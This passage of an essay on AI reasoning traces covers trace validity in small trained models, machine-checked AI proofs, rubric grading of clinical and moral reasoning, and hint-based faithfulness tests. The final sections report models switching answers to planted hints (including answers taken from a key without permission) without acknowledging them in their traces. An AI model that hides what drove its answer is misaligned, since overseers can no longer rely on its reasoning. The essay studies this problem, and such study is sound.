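Some of the 234 may be harmless substitutions, such as A for Q. Even if all of them were, 516 invalid traces would remain, or 21.7% of the correct answers. The exact percentage depends on how strict the standard is, but under either standard the share rises from almost nothing to a substantial level.

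More training made little difference. With twice as many training steps, about 29% of correct answers at 23 operations still had invalid traces, even though the model had seen only valid traces and had no incentive to hide anything. Puduppully and colleagues stress that their models are tiny and that the percentages should not be applied to the largest systems. They also point out that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network, and that their experiments don't measure faithfulness.

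Even a valid trace may give a false impression of how the model works. Ye and colleagues noticed that models on iGSM compute only what the question requires, and inferred that the models plan ahead. But the training traces also left out unnecessary steps. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces that computed everything in the problem, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

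They also changed the question while leaving the rest of each problem the same. When asked only for the manatee's salivary glands, the original model tends to go on to compute the organs of the marsh, which the old question required, but it almost never computes the walruses. Only 3.7% of correct answers at 20 operations included unnecessary quantities, but at least 89% of those quantities lay on the path to the old question. The model seems to have partly learned to follow the chain of quantities to its end, where the question always was in training.

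### Traces about other problems

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces that could not be valid. They made one set by swapping traces between problems. They asked a model trained on this set how many bones a shark has. The problem listed only one bone count for the shark, equal to the bass's, which was 11. The model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, each giving a value of 0, then correctly answered 11.

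The swapped model answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly without writing a single valid trace. The irrelevant traces did not necessarily help, since a model trained to give the answer with no trace scored 88%. Most of the test problems were short enough to solve without written steps, and on problems with 15 operations the swapped model scored only 20%. Beyond the training range it scored 16–17%, barely better than answering 0 every time, which scores about 15%.

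In the scrambled training traces, the words and symbols of the opening sentences were in random order, while the later sentences were intact. With 10% of the sentences scrambled, the model was as accurate as one trained on clean traces, even on 23-operation problems. With 30% scrambled, it solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model without traces. Neither model trained on scrambled traces produced a trace that passed the checker. So a trace can greatly help a model reach the answer without being a derivation of it. However, the intact sentences still looked like ordinary working, and the scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers. Many steps can be good even when the verified solution rate is zero, which is a reason to report the step validity rate as well.

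### Searching a maze

Puduppully and colleagues followed the design of earlier maze experiments from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces recorded the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm.

A\* gives each cell a score f = g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start and h estimates the number remaining. Here h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. With a start at (1, 3) and a goal at (2, 5), the start cell has g = 0 and h = 1 + 2 = 3. The algorithm keeps a list of open cells. It repeatedly closes the one with the lowest f and opens its free neighbours, until it closes the goal.

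Each line of a trace opens or closes a cell and gives its g and h values, so a program can replay the search. The program rejects a trace that enters a wall, opens a cell not next to the one just closed, closes a cell that isn't open, never reaches the goal, or gives a different path from the one the search found. Valmeekam and colleagues did not require the search or the path to be optimal, so a trace that closed cells in a poor order could pass even though A\* would never have produced it.

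The model trained on one type of maze solved 79.9% of new mazes of that type, and 97.7% of those solutions had valid traces. A model trained on cave-like mazes with loops solved 56.2% of mazes of that type, and 81.1% of those solutions had valid traces. As in iGSM, validity fell with length. In a separate experiment, 87.9% of correct solutions had valid traces within the training range, compared with 51.8% on the longest mazes.

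Swapping traces had a different effect here than in iGSM. On the first type of maze, a model trained on traces from unrelated mazes solved 83.3%, slightly more than the model trained on correct traces. The irrelevant traces clearly helped, since a model trained on solutions alone solved 10%. On one unfamiliar type of maze, the cave model trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for the version trained on correct traces.

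Puduppully and colleagues suggest an explanation for the discrepancy. Unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on a grid of the same size, whereas longer iGSM problems require more calculations in sequence. The content of the trace may matter only when the model can't do enough of the work in a single pass. Kambhampati is an author of both studies, so a replication by another group would be useful.

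Valmeekam and colleagues then continued training with rewards for correct solutions, using the method that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The cave model's accuracy on its own type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on the first type gained about ten points in accuracy, and its validity stayed at 97–98%. So rewarding correct solutions can make traces less valid, but doesn't always.

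### The objection that the models are obsolete

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that sceptical results on AI reasoning from a team at Apple were wrong. He attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

An objection similar to Bubeck's applies to iGSM and the mazes, though he was not talking about either. Nobody would use a 124-million-parameter model for serious work, and current models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they fine-tuned a pretrained model of 8 billion parameters, but that model is still small.

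The objection is weaker as a defence of traces. The Apple team reported that accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles, so a newer model can refute that finding by solving them. But solving them wouldn't show that its traces are valid, since the iGSM models wrote invalid traces for some of the thousands of problems they got right. A published proof wouldn't show this either, because the finished proof may differ greatly from the trace behind it. The obvious test is to run a current model on problems that have a mechanical checker and grade its raw traces. For the leading closed models, only the companies that run them can do this.

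### A proof checked by machine

The history of an argument matters much less once the proof is finished. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line in the complex plane. These zeros determine how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than as a conventional paper.

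Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. *Hindustan Times' Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how it tests an argument for gaps using basic logical axioms. A Lean proof that 91 is not prime could supply the factors 7 and 13. The kernel would multiply them, compare the result with 91 and apply the definition of a prime. A proof that supplied 3 and 30 instead would fail.

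The kernel has no information about where a proof came from. The file would pass whether Claude found the key idea by insight, by trial and error or by adapting something in its training data, and even if its traces were full of invalid steps. Here the view that justification is independent of discovery holds almost completely.

Lean can confirm that a proof matches a formal statement, but people still had to check that the statement was the right theorem, since a flawless proof of a slightly different one would also pass. The day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

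Someone writing a Lean proof could also cheat by assuming what the proof needs as an extra axiom. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled 175,187 Lean modules and examined the axioms behind the theorems. Another checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million declarations.

### Whether 17 million lines can convince a person

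The theorem is proved, but nobody has followed the whole proof. Reading the original file at one line per second, day and night, would take 197 days. It is therefore not obvious what justifies a mathematician in believing the theorem.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised this problem in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979). Three years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match, using a computer to check far more cases than anyone could work through by hand. Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look it over, verify it and be convinced without relying on anything outside it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on engineering evidence that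 the machine worked. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof and letting something like experiment into mathematics.

Tymoczko told a story about Simon, a brilliant mathematician on Mars. At first Simon proves his results in the normal way. Later he starts to announce that he has verified a result by an argument too long to write out, and because his record is so good, his colleagues begin to cite "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form. We may have much better grounds for trusting the computer than for trusting Simon, but they are still grounds for trusting a source, and they don't let anyone see why the theorem is true.

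Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability matters only because people need it to check a proof. In his view, a proof too long to survey is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and checking it another way is enough. Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that relying on a computer can be like relying on one's own memory or on another person's word. He held that such reliance can be reasonable without making the resulting knowledge an empirical conclusion about the machine.

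Human mathematics offers Teller and Burge some support. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages by many authors, and most mathematicians who use it have read only a fraction. They trust colleagues, who, unlike a proof checker, can lose concentration. Lean is also a much better source than Simon. Simon's colleagues have only his word, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run the Lean file again with checkers that different people wrote in different languages. The Hindustan Times notes that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to turn up in another.

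It seems that the 17 million lines justify the theorem and that a person can be fully justified in believing it. In the terms used earlier, the proof gives sufficient reasons for the theorem, but she believes it because reliable checkers accepted the proof, not because of the argument it contains. Their acceptance is an excellent basis for belief. It also largely avoids the generality problem for reliability theories, because the kernel does one narrow job and everyone agrees what that job is.

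Boghossian's example of the leap from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem suggested that a justification must proceed in steps someone can follow. In a Lean proof, each step is small enough to check, but the whole proof is too long for anyone to hold in mind.

The drawback is a loss of understanding. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that mathematicians had assumed the Riemann hypothesis for decades, so almost nobody needed persuading that it was true. They hoped a proof would reveal new mathematics. According to TecnoAndroid, the mathematician James Maynard has distinguished establishing a theorem from explaining why it is true, which would mean isolating the essential ideas in this enormous file. Mint quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

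In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he was just as frank about the code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." Like the padded traces in iGSM, a proof can contain any amount of useless material and still be valid. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that a team of mathematicians soon cut the code to about 76,000 lines. Reading it at one line per second would take 21 hours, which is too short to learn the mathematics, but a person could now have the patience to read it all. Surveyability therefore depends partly on effort, since a proof that nobody can survey today may become readable as people simplify it.

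### The unit distance proof and its missing trace

Readers could follow another AI proof from the start. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does somewhat better, and conjectured that the maximum grows no faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n increases. The model showed that, for infinitely many n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

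Erdős's construction can be understood through the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries and yield more unit distances. It used established results from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist.

Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper to explain it. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". He, Sawin and their colleagues later used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. A mathematician who works through this proof can believe the result because of the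 argument itself and use its ideas elsewhere. The Lean file for the Riemann hypothesis offers greater certainty, but nobody can yet use it in that way.

OpenAI's announcement links to an "abridged version" of the model's trace. Smithsonian Magazine describes this version as a rewritten summary, and Quanta Magazine reports that two human experts produced it with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. Bubeck nevertheless told Quanta that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it.

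The proof of the theorem doesn't depend on the summary. But Bubeck also cited the chain of thought to support his view that the model reasons as a human would, and an edited text is poor evidence for that. A mathematician who checked every step of the summary would be grading the combined work of the model and the editors. She couldn't tell whether the editors had repaired or left out an invalid step from the original trace.

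## Judging premises and weighing reasons where no proof is possible

A Lean proof can settle a theorem because it starts from a few axioms that mathematicians accept. Most questions people ask models have no such starting point. A trace about a patient or a moral dilemma starts from claims that a reader could dispute, and even good reasons leave some chance that the conclusion is wrong.

A logically valid trace may still fail to justify its answer. One of its premises may be false, like the claim that 91 is divisible by 3. A premise can also be true but unsupported, as when a model guesses a figure and happens to be right. Or every premise may be true and well supported, but the model has picked only those that favour its answer. This last fault is the hardest to notice because checking each premise would reveal no error.

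### What entitles a model to a premise

A trace that had to argue for every premise would never end. Philosophers call the right to rely on a claim without arguing for it *entitlement*. Tyler Burge argued in "Content Preservation" (1993) that a person is entitled to accept what someone tells her if she understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it. A model might be similarly entitled to rely on a claim if it cites a source for it, got it from a tool, or has been reliable on claims of that kind.

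*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) examines what connects a model's output to the facts. In the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", the figure might have come from a calibrated instrument, or a model might have written it because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same either way, but a different amount of lead in the sample would have changed the figure only in the first case.

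Reynolds distinguishes inherited correction from live correction. Training texts reflect centuries of people checking and correcting each other, and a model can inherit some of the resulting accuracy. After training, new facts can affect its answers only through a live route, such as a search or a measurement. Reynolds calls both relations "answerability", meaning exposure to correction by the facts, not readiness to defend one's reasons.

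A live route allows errors to be caught and repaired only if it meets five conditions:

1. Information about the relevant fact reaches the model or the tools and people working with it.
2. They can detect a mismatch between the fact and the output.
3. The check doesn't simply repeat the model's own mistake.
4. The mismatch is specific enough to guide a correction.
5. The correction improves the output in time to matter.

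A thermometer with an accurate drift alarm fails the fifth condition if everyone ignores the alarm.

Each of these sources of entitlement can fail. A good record on well-documented history doesn't entitle a model to a premise about this morning's blood test, so a reliabilist would have to check the model's record on claims of that kind. Reynolds expects models without live routes to do worst on recent events, obscure sources, exact quantities and details such as quotations and author lists. A search may return an outdated page, or a passage that shares the question's wording but doesn't address it, and the trace then cites a source that doesn't support its premise. A tool helps only if the model calls the right one and uses its result. Agreement among several sampled answers adds little, since one mistaken belief could have produced them all.

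Reynolds's account is theoretical, and its predictions still need testing. Though it concerns how outputs come to be right, not when a premise is justified, it implies that graders need more than the correct answer. A grader who knows how much lead the sample contains can tell whether the premise is true, but needs the instrument's log to tell whether the model was justified in using it.

Models often fail to show what entitles them to a conclusion, even when they can apparently recall the relevant rule. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,536 medical items in Chinese. On multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines, every model got at least 97.5% right. Another 365 items gave the model a laboratory report without stating the problem. On these, the models averaged 77% of the points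 for identifying relevant information, but only 16.5% for stating the applicable rule and naming a source for it. They averaged 37% for applying the evidence to the patient, so some probably used a rule correctly without citing it.

### Reasons that further facts can defeat

Adding premises to a valid deduction never makes it invalid. Most everyday reasoning is *defeasible*, meaning that its reasons support a conclusion without proving it, so new information, called a defeater, can cancel that support. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. Suppose you conclude that an object is red because it looks red. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false, such as a trustworthy friend who has seen the object in daylight telling you it is white. An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion. If you learn that a red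 lamp is shining on the object, its looking red is no longer a good reason to think it is red, though the lamp doesn't suggest that it is some other colour. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) also lists *undermining*, which attacks a premise. A defeater can itself be defeated. If the lamp turns out to be off, the object's appearance is again a reason to think it is red.

Because a single fact can weaken a conclusion this much, a reasoner can't leave out relevant facts. Rudolf Carnap called this the requirement of total evidence, meaning that a judgment of probability should take account of everything the person knows that bears on it. A proof has no such requirement. For example, nothing else anyone knows about 91 could weaken the proof that it isn't prime because it equals 7 × 13.

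Suppose a model writes this trace about a 70-year-old woman: "Her potassium is 6.8 mmol/L, and the normal limit is about 5. She takes ramipril, which can raise potassium. She has dangerously high potassium and needs insulin now." All the findings are correct, and insulin with glucose is a standard emergency treatment. But the same laboratory report shows heavy haemolysis, meaning that red blood cells burst in the sample. Red cells contain far more potassium than the fluid around them, so a damaged sample can give a high reading when the patient's level is normal.

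The haemolysis result undercuts the diagnosis. Suppose that one in ten patients like her has potassium this high, and that an undamaged sample gives such a reading for 90% of them and 1% of the others. Her probability of having it would then be 0.09/(0.09 + 0.009), or 91%. If haemolysis raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 50%, the probability falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.45), or 17%. If it raised the rate to 90%, the reading would be equally likely whether or not her potassium was high, and the probability would return to 10%. A normal result from a second, undamaged sample would rebut the diagnosis and push the probability below 10%.

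Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses*, offer criteria for grading such a trace from 1 to 5. They don't require each step to follow with certainty, only to be clinically defensible given the evidence available. The potassium trace might get these marks:

| Criterion | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4 | The reading, the normal limit and the effect of ramipril are all correct |
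| Support for each step | 1 | The available evidence discredits the key reading, and the conclusion could lead to harmful treatment |
| Coherence | 5 | Each step leads clearly to the next |
| Efficiency | 5 | Nothing is irrelevant |
| Completeness | 2 | One critical finding is missing |
| Safety-critical error | Yes | Insulin could dangerously lower her blood sugar and potassium |

The five marks average 3.4, which looks tolerable even though the advice could kill her. Jiang and colleagues include a separate flag for safety-critical errors, which prevents good marks elsewhere from hiding the fault. A marker who saw only the trace would probably give 4 or 5 for support and completeness too, because only the laboratory report reveals the omission. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians using the rubric agree on their marks.

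The trace meets the first of the four requirements, since its findings would make the diagnosis likely if they were the only evidence. It fails the second because it leaves out a defeater, the haemolysis result. If nobody gave the model that result, its conclusion may fit the evidence it had, but the trace still can't justify the treatment to a doctor who has seen the full report.

Real traces contain similar faults. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that diagnosed a common type of lymphoma without requesting the genetic test that would have revealed a different one. Another model described a patient's dark brown lesions as unusual for Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that usually looks violet, and listed lymphoma as an alternative, but kept the sarcoma diagnosis. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical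 Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a model used to classify failures in simulated oral exams counted 291 cases of premature diagnosis and 90 of inadequate investigation.

In controlled tests, too, models sometimes keep a conclusion after noticing evidence against it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave models general rules about invented things, so that they couldn't rely on memory, and then revealed one fact at a time. After each fact, it asked them whether a conclusion still held and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. When a fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model recognised that it weakened the conclusion 95.4% of the time, but gave the right new verdict only 20.3% of the time. Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate with supporting facts than with defeating ones. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the gap fell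 to 1 point. Reasoning first doesn't always prevent the error, though, since GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model too.

Newer models do better but still have trouble identifying defeaters. Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models, none of them from Anthropic or among OpenAI's closed models, on formal problems that a program could check. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% overall but fully solved only 57.5% of the problems that required finding where the support for a claim failed and which defeaters were responsible. Its partial-credit score on those problems was 93.6 out of 100, so it usually found most of the answer.

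### Grading moral reasoning by rubric

No experiment can settle a moral dilemma, so graders need another standard. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write one for *MoReBench*. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, an expert listed at least 20 things that a good response should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed the list. The model advises a person in some dilemmas and must act by itself in others.

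The 23,018 criteria have weights from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response that meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0. A separate model decides whether a trace meets each criterion. These are the average shares of criteria that the traces of 14 models satisfied:

| What the criteria cover | Average | Range |
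|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1–69.1% |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1–71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% | 26.9–65.1% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1% | 27.0–71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0–85.5% |

In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning missed that students who relied on the tutor might think less independently and so do worse at their next tournament, while GPT-5-mini's reasoning included this point. The comparison between companies is rough because the closed models' "traces" were usually summaries.

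The low scores may be due more to the criteria than to the models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) points out that the benchmark's own instructions call for criteria that most good responses would meet, not ones tied to a single line of argument. A model checked 11,450 of the criteria against this rule and rewrote the 44% that failed, and a second model reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models' final responses rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

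Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality much better than the original scores suggest. But the rewritten criteria are also much less demanding. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on them, and the far larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. A test that barely separates these two models probably measures whether a response mentions the right considerations more than how well it weighs them. Zhu and Lazar say that such rubrics can't establish whether a recommendation coheres with the argument for it.

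They also complain that, without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60 is good. Chiu and colleagues did collect a small comparison, in which experts wrote their own high-quality arguments of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. These arguments scored only 0.53 to 0.55 on average, where 1 is perfect, so a middling score is weak evidence of bad reasoning.

### Whether moral language is a learned register

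Models might score well on such criteria by sounding like moral philosophers. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife when he can't afford to buy it. Each model answered in three styles, one of them a moral philosopher's, and other models sorted the 600 or more responses into the stages.

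The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for human adults. About half of adults reason at the fourth stage, which appeals to rules and social order, but only 10% of the responses were at that stage. The models' stages hardly changed from one dilemma to another. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of lower stages. They call the pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without what normally lies behind it.

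The figures show that models favour this language, but the rest of the argument is weaker. A person who had thought carefully about ethics might also reason at a high stage in every dilemma. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not their choices. Two people at the same stage can disagree about stealing the drug, so it is unclear what makes a choice "low-stage". Kasat and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity, because the highest stages resemble what companies train models to express, and the judges had similar training. They did not check the judges against human ratings.

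A model's reasons aren't bad just because it learned the moral language it expresses them in. People also learn moral language from others, and whether an appeal to human dignity is good depends on how well it applies to the case. But a grader may reward the language itself rather than the reasons. Kasat and colleagues suggest testing models on dilemmas where the most impressive-sounding answer supports the wrong action. The same dilemmas would test graders just as well.

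### Making ethical reasoning revisable

If moral reasons are defeasible, a good reasoner should change its conclusion when someone answers its objections. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, tried to achieve this with instructions alone. Their prompt tells a model to introduce a protagonist, list everyone the decision affects, trace the consequences for each, state what is uncertain and only then decide. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, four models named at most one affected party in 15–31% of responses and expressed no uncertainty in 50–72%. With the new prompt, the first rate fell to about 1% or less and the second to 1–24%. But the prompt explicitly asks for affected parties and uncertainty, so the improvement mainly shows that the models follow instructions.

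In another experiment, three AI agents argued as the person deciding, the person most affected and a third party. When they could only debate and choose from a fixed list of actions, all three agreed in 6% of debates. In a later version, a moderator model drafted a compromise. No agent rejected it, but every agent wanted changes. The moderator then revised the proposal to address their requests, and the agents had to accept or reject the revision. Of 100 debates, 82 reached this vote, and all three agents accepted in 78 of those. Four of the 246 individual votes (1.6%) were rejections, all in cases where satisfying one party harmed another.

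Cooper and Velásquez interpret the agents' acceptance as revision in response to reasons. But the final vote also removed the option to request more changes, so the agents may have accepted because the only alternative was outright rejection. Holding the same vote on a proposal that ignored their objections would help separate these explanations. If the agents accepted that proposal too, the first result would show compliance rather than sensitivity to reasons.

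### Whether the grade measures only taste

Competent people disagree about hard diagnoses and moral dilemmas. If they also disagree about which reasons are good, a grade may reflect only the rubric writer's preferences. Zhu and Lazar's experiment gives some support to this objection, since rewriting fewer than half of the criteria raised every model's score by at least 16.8 points.

Judges disagree more about some questions than others. Zhao and colleagues compared each of three physicians' marks with a reference based on the other two, using a score on which 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.93 for whether a response contained a critical error, but only 0.80 for whether it applied the evidence correctly. Physicians would presumably agree that the potassium trace is dangerous, even if they disagreed about how to treat the patient once a second sample came back. But the physicians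 in the study were applying criteria that others had written, so they could agree that a response met a criterion without agreeing that the criterion was a good one.

A rubric can also allow for several sound conclusions. Experts working for Chiu and colleagues wrote arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 dilemmas, and the two sides' average scores differed by an amount well within chance. Scores under these criteria apparently depend more on how someone argues than on which side they take, although 30 cases are too few to reveal a small bias.

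Medical schools go further and include expert disagreement in the marking. In a script concordance test, students read about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then say how much a new piece of information strengthens or weakens the diagnosis. As *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance Tests* explains, their marks depend on how a panel of experts answered. Under the usual method, if six of ten experts say that haemolysis greatly weakens the potassium diagnosis and three say that it slightly weakens it, the first answer earns 1 point and the second earns 0.5. But if the whole panel makes the same mistake, a student who avoids it earns no points.

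Some philosophers defend the *uniqueness thesis*, that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to any claim: believing it, disbelieving it or suspending judgment. Others, called *permissivists*, think reasonable people can sometimes reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Roger White argued against permissivism in 2005 by imagining a juror whose evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She might as well take a pill that gives her one of the beliefs at random, which seems absurd. Permissivists can reply that people reasonably differ in how they weigh the risk of believing something false against the risk of missing something true. A juror who has settled how to weigh these risks has no reason to take the pill.

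Grading is not a matter of taste under either the uniqueness thesis or permissivism. If the uniqueness thesis is true, then when two judges reach different verdicts on the same evidence, at least one is mistaken. If permissivism is true, some evidence supports several verdicts, but a trace can still fail by relying on a false premise or leaving out a defeater. Grading would be a matter of taste only if every conclusion were equally well supported, and permissivists don't claim that.

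Taste, or something close to it, affects the weights. Suppose one trace deals well with honesty but neglects loyalty, and another does the reverse. A rubric that gives honesty +3 and loyalty +2 ranks the first trace higher, and swapping the weights reverses the order. Evidence alone may not settle which weights are right, because the choice also depends on values. Graders can limit the problem by publishing the marks for each criterion and ranking one trace above another only when the order holds under every reasonable set of weights.

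## How faithfulness to the computation is defined and tested

Whether a reasoning trace is faithful depends on what happened inside the model, which is hard to determine, but it doesn't depend on anyone's values. By contrast, people who weigh honesty and loyalty differently can reasonably give the same moral argument different grades. Many researchers take faithfulness for granted. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces. It flagged 217 whose methods or safety arguments would fail if the traces were unfaithful, though a human check of 100 papers suggests that it overcounted somewhat.

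### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct *causal abstraction* of the computation, meaning a simplified account that keeps only the causes that matter. A faithful trace therefore doesn't have to report every activation. They divide faithfulness into four conditions, which a school problem can illustrate. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. Its trace uses Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm for the longest side, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

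- *Causal relevance*: each step makes a difference. If someone could replace "the longest side is 13" with its negation and the model still answered 30, that step would be irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion rests on the steps. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model copies it and answers 32. Its work on the longest side did not lead to that answer.
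- *Completeness*: the trace discloses every critical cause. A trace that ends in 32 without mentioning the line in the prompt is incomplete.
- *Soundness*: the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning for the subject, such as logic or law.

Soundness differs from the other three conditions because Barez and colleagues use the word to mean correct reasoning, which is a standard for arguments rather than for a trace's accuracy about the model. They also waver on whether faithfulness requires it. They say it is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then describe the four conditions as jointly necessary. If soundness were necessary, a model that actually judged 91 by its last digit could never report this faithfully.

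Their own summary avoids the problem by saying that a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. It seems best to define faithfulness by this kind of accuracy, along with relevance, dependence and completeness, and to treat soundness as part of justification.

Readers can sometimes spot unfaithfulness from the text alone. If a trace calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 but then adds 13 to the other two sides without explanation, the model must have got the 13 from somewhere else. Most traces contain no such discrepancy, so researchers have to experiment on the model.

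### Planting a hint

Nobody can list everything that influenced an answer, but a researcher can add one influence and see whether the trace reports it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, say C. One of the hints claims that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
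3. Keep the case only if the model switches to C.
4. Have a judge, usually another model, decide whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning traces acknowledge the hint. If 30 out of 100 answers switch and 12 of their traces acknowledge the hint, the score is 40%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with a subtler cue. They arranged the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the traces never mentioned the pattern and gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude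 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young used the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions and found much higher rates of acknowledgment. Of the 10,276 answers that switched, 69.7% came with a trace that acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint. Separately, a program searched the traces for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of models.

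| What the hint claims | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

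The phrase search and the judge differ most on the professor hint. A trace might include the professor's preference for C and a plan to solve the problem independently, then end with C. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a judge who asks whether the trace relies on the professor may not. Neither result is obviously wrong, because the trace discloses the hint but misstates its role.

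DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests three possible reasons: the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and the judge accepted more as an acknowledgment. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

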